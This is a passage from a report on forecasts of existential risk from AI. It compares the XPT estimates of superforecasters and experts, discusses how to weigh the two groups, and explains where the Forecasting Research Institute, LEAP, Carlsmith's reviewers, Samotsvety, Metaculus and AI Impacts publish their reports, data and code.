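Another reader complained that it's unclear what forecasts of AI risk assume about people's efforts to prevent a disaster. If astronomers were certain they could deflect any dangerous asteroid, the risk of an impact would be close to zero, but that would be a bad reason to cancel the deflection programme. Astronomers can avoid this mistake by estimating the risk if nobody acts. The reader saw no equivalent estimate for AI, because people build it and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a good product. At least some XPT teams gave low estimates partly because they expected governments to regulate AI. A government that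 cited 0.38% as a reason not to regulate would undermine the estimate it relied on. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, but forecasters can estimate the risk with and without a policy, as biosecurity experts did for safeguards on language models.

### Superforecasters or AI experts

The freeze would be worth its cost under a weighted average of the two groups' estimates, 0.38% and 3%, if the AI experts' 3% got more than about a third of the weight. Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two estimates, but anyone who uses them still has to decide how much to trust each.

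Superforecasters have a record of accuracy and are practiced at weighing different kinds of evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust them over AI experts if they had to choose, because past research found that trained forecasters did better than specialists. The main argument for the experts is that AI may be changing so fast that only people working on the newest systems understand what is coming. The two groups were about equally accurate on the resolved XPT questions, so those results don't show which group to trust.

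In the 25-year study, specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Tetlock and colleagues think the nuclear specialists knew which few things to check, such as whether a country had an active weapons programme and felt threatened. AI researchers may have similar knowledge about what AI systems will be able to do, but they probably know less about whether governments and armies could stop a hostile one. It may therefore be better to trust different groups on different parts of the question than to give each group a single weight.

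Tetlock and colleagues had also expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers they studied, but the nuclear specialists did so less than non-specialists. When the specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. These results come from one field, and people who choose to study AI risk may be different.

It's also unclear how expert the XPT's AI experts were. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, saying he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, but if the rest were similar, the AI experts' inside knowledge is a weak reason to trust their 3% estimate.

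Neither the superforecasters nor the experts were a random sample. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they didn't think the risks were serious. He suspects that some of the most worried experts were too busy working on the risks to join. If both patterns were common, the real gap between the two groups is wider than the published one.

The experts' estimate was also less stable than the superforecasters'. Their median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% when they first forecast alone to 3% at the end, while the superforecasters' median fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The experts may have found the superforecasters' arguments persuasive, but Karger thinks news about AI safety could also explain the change. Many experts also dropped out, which may have affected the median.

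### Where the figures have been used

Matt Clancy used the XPT's forecasts in a report on whether the benefits of scientific research outweigh the dangers of new technology. He published one set of results using the superforecasters' numbers and another using the experts', and according to Rodriguez and Harris, the two differed greatly.

US intelligence agencies have experimented with crowd forecasts, though on geopolitical events rather than extinction. Karger cites a study by Michael Horowitz and colleagues, which found that the agencies didn't include the forecasts in their internal reports even though they were accurate. Analysts had little reason to take part, because a bad forecast could embarrass them and people might soon forget a good one. Decision-makers also wanted to know the reasons behind a number before relying on it.

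Narayanan and Kapoor also want forecasters of AI risk to explain their estimates. They praise the XPT for publishing its participants' reasoning, and think policymakers should ignore surveys that report only a group of researchers' combined answers.

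## Where the reports, data and code are published

The full reports behind most of these forecasts are free to read online. The Forecasting Research Institute's XPT and adversarial collaboration also have shorter, peer-reviewed articles. In both cases, the report and the article each include material the other lacks, so which to cite depends on the claim.

### Forecasting Research Institute

The table lists the Forecasting Research Institute's main publications on AI risk, including two not mentioned earlier in this report. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the second write-up of the adversarial collaboration, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) is the white paper on LEAP. Where the table gives an exact date, it is the day the Institute announced the report.

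| Title | Authors | Date | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Forecasting Existential Risks* (XPT, full report) | Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs, Hickman, Hadshar, Gamin, Smith, Williams, McCaslin, Thomas, Tetlock | 10 July 2023 | The Institute |
| *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (XPT, article) | Karger, Rosenberg, Jacobs, Hickman, Tetlock | 2025 | *International Journal of Forecasting*, 41(2), 499–516 |
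| *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (adversarial collaboration, full report) | Rosenberg, Karger, Morris, Hickman, Hadshar, Jacobs, Tetlock | 11 March 2024 | The Institute |
| *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (adversarial collaboration, article) | Rosenberg, Karger, Jacobs, Hickman, Morris, Durland, Kuusela, Tetlock | 2025 | *Risk Analysis*, 45(12), 4350–4366 |
| *Conditional Trees* | McCaslin, Rosenberg, Karger, Morris, Hickman, Kuusela, Glover, Jacobs, Tetlock | 12 August 2024 | The Institute, Working Paper 3 |
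| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | The Institute | 1 July 2025 | The Institute, preprint |
| *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* | The Institute | 2 September 2025 | The Institute |
| *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* | Murphy, Rosenberg and 21 others | 10 November 2025 | The Institute, Working Paper 5 |

The two journal articles went through peer review. The others are the Forecasting Research Institute's own publications, although The Unjournal commissioned two public reviews of the full XPT report. The Institute's reports are free to read, but only ScienceDirect subscribers can read the full text of the XPT article there. In March 2026 the Institute's research page still listed the XPT, the adversarial collaboration, the check on near-term accuracy, the biorisk study and LEAP.

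### Which version of the XPT to cite

The full report is more than 750 pages long, and the article is 18. Anyone quoting a group's probability for a particular date, or a team's argument, will usually need the full report. It also has an appendix on how the organisers recruited people and the results of the public survey. The article better explains why the two sides failed to persuade each other.

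If a number differs between the report and the article, I would cite the article, which is later and has been reviewed. I would also mention the report's figure, since most of the public discussion dates from 2023 and quotes the report.

The article and the full report also use "generalists" for different groups. In the article, Karger and colleagues call the two groups "specialists" and "generalists", and the generalists are the superforecasters. In the full report, the generalists are 15 of the *experts*. A reader who misses this could attribute a forecast to the wrong group.

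Between July and September 2023, the Institute wrote a series of posts that are shorter and easier to read than the full report. Separate posts cover AI risk, AI timelines, nuclear risk, biological risk and results that cut across subjects, and two more compare the forecasts with the inputs to well-known models of AI timelines. The posts aren't always reliable on basic facts. The series introduction, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, swaps the numbers of experts and superforecasters. The Institute's research page has a third version, with "over 200" participants. The full report's numbers are the ones to use.

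The code for the full report is in *xpt-lib*, the Forecasting Research Institute's R package on GitHub. The installation instructions include copying a "private repository", presumably because they were written before the Institute released the package.

### Data from the adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute's replication package for this study, *adversarial-collab*, includes participants' individual forecasts. FORECASTS.csv has their conditional forecasts on each crux, with a column that identifies the person. To reproduce the figures and tables, a reader first installs a separate library that calculates the value of information and the value of discrimination, then runs RUN.Rmd.

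Readers can use this file to check whether removing one participant changes the ranking of cruxes, or to combine the forecasts in a different way.

The full report lists participants' forecasts under aliases, so most readers can't tell whose they are. This is a sensible compromise for a study that asked people to estimate the probability of human extinction and then argue about their estimates, but it stops outsiders from comparing a participant's forecasts with their public statements.

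The package reproduces the 2024 report, not the 2025 article, so the report is the right citation for a claim that depends on the code or on a particular crux. The article's subtitle, *Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*, suggests that the main difference in emphasis is the article's focus on the method's limits, while the report was about both its potential and its pitfalls. Rose Hadshar is an author only of the report, and Harrison Durland and Otto Kuusela only of the article. The journal is the better source for the article's authors and date, because the website Longterm Wiki credits Rosenberg and colleagues' article to four unrelated people and dates it to 2017.

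### Data from the conditional trees study

McCaslin and colleagues link to data from all four of their surveys: the quick filtering round, the main survey, a supplementary survey, and the survey on combinations of events. At least some of the data is in Excel files. They also provide a guide for running the interviews and an online calculator for both value measures. They follow each outside link with an archived copy in case the original page disappears.

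Each interview question in the files has a code, such as CX50, whose digits stand for the year, in this case 2050. Codes that begin with STQ belong to questions from forecasting platforms. The years aren't fully consistent. For example, one question listed under 2027, about whether young AI researchers take safety seriously, has criteria that run to 2030.

The report's first appendix puts a summary of what each expert said in the interview next to the question that the Institute's staff wrote from it, so readers can judge how much the meaning changed. Some questions left out of the survey have the words "not completed" in place of resolution criteria. The Institute also removed a name from one expert's scenario about someone running for president.

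The report's diagram of how experts would change their minds shows probabilities before and after three events, but calculating each event's value of information from these probabilities won't reproduce the published scores. For the diagram, McCaslin and colleagues multiplied the whole group's average risk by the average relative change for each event, because different experts answered different questions. For the scores, they calculated a value for each person and then averaged the results, so a new analysis should also start from the individual answers.

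The researchers developed the measure the report relies on most, the percentage of the maximum value of information, after collecting the answers, so participants can't have been aiming for a high score on it.

### LEAP

The white paper explains the LEAP project as a whole, and each survey wave has its own report on the LEAP website. The website also has a Forecast Explorer and pages on the panel and the methodology. The Forecasting Research Institute's newsletter covers the highlights. Its post on the fourth wave, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, refers readers to the wave report for question details and the analysis of rationales.

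For any particular forecast, the wave report is the one to cite. The white paper is already too old for most purposes, since it came out ten days before the fourth wave began, and the questions about catastrophe were in the ninth. (Arvind Narayanan, the critic of using extinction probabilities in policy, is one of its 23 authors.)

It helps to cite LEAP results with the wave number and the number of people who answered. Not everyone answers every wave. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The wave number matters because the Forecasting Research Institute has started to repeat questions. Its post on the eighth wave, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), reports new answers to a question from the first wave, in summer 2025, so a citation to "LEAP" alone could refer to either set of answers.

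The project is due to last three years, so more waves should follow.

### Good Judgment and Samotsvety

Joseph Carlsmith's page *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* is the best starting point for Good Judgment's forecasts. The superforecasters' individual answers from September 2022 are public. For May 2023, the group medians are the figures to cite.

A separate public spreadsheet covers the people who reviewed Carlsmith's report before the superforecasters did. It has a row for each of 12 reviewers, two of them anonymous, with their main objections, their probability for each premise, their overall estimate and a link to the full review. Carlsmith's answers are at the bottom, including his original overall estimate rather than his later one.

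The spreadsheet shows who disagrees with which premise, but it isn't ready for statistical analysis. Some cells are empty because the reviewer gave no number. Nate Soares merged several premises into one, so his answers don't line up with the columns. One anonymous reviewer may have misread a premise, as a note beside their very low answer suggests. The overall estimates aren't necessarily the products of the other columns. Most of the full reviews are Google Docs, which their owners can edit or delete, so it is safer to keep a copy of any review being quoted.

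Samotsvety's posts are free to read and are not peer-reviewed. The October 2024 post gives the individual answers on AI, which readers can combine using other methods, while the September 2022 post gives only ranges and combined figures.

### Metaculus and AI Impacts

Metaculus question pages are free to read. The figures on them change, so a citation needs the date, the number of forecasters, the exact title and any condition. It is also sensible to save a copy of the page.

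*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace and colleagues, is the main source for AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Katja Grace's shorter 2024 post on the survey is easier to read and has public comments below it, and AI Impacts' FAQ answers common criticisms. Writers citing a figure should say which of the three extinction questions it comes from.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), a report AI Impacts published in December 2024, is also useful for researchers working with the answers about timing. It covers the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, but not the fourth.

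### Collections of estimates

Michael Aird's *Database of existential risk estimates* is a public spreadsheet that lists estimates from many sources side by side, with an accompanying post on the pros and cons of stating such probabilities. Aird built it partly because so many people had based their idea of the risk on one source, the 2008 Oxford conference survey. He suspected that the survey's figures had influenced major decisions and wrote that they had contributed to his own career change.

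Aird intended the database as a "living document" and asked readers to suggest additions in comments, which he would check and copy in. In a later note, he says he thinks his more recent database of nuclear risk estimates has a better design, and he offers to replace this spreadsheet with a link to an improved copy if somebody makes one. The spreadsheet is therefore safer to use for finding older estimates than as a current list. An estimate may exist even if the spreadsheet doesn't include it, and comparing any two entries requires checking the definition and deadline in the original sources.

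*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* (2020) compares the methods that researchers have used to estimate the likelihood of existential hazards. It calls for more critical thought about which method to choose and for more structured ways of asking experts. Open Book Publishers has reprinted it as a chapter in a free book, where a short introduction points to neighbouring chapters on the Delphi method and on the use of historical data. The review is older than every forecast in the Institute's table, so it does not cover recent results.
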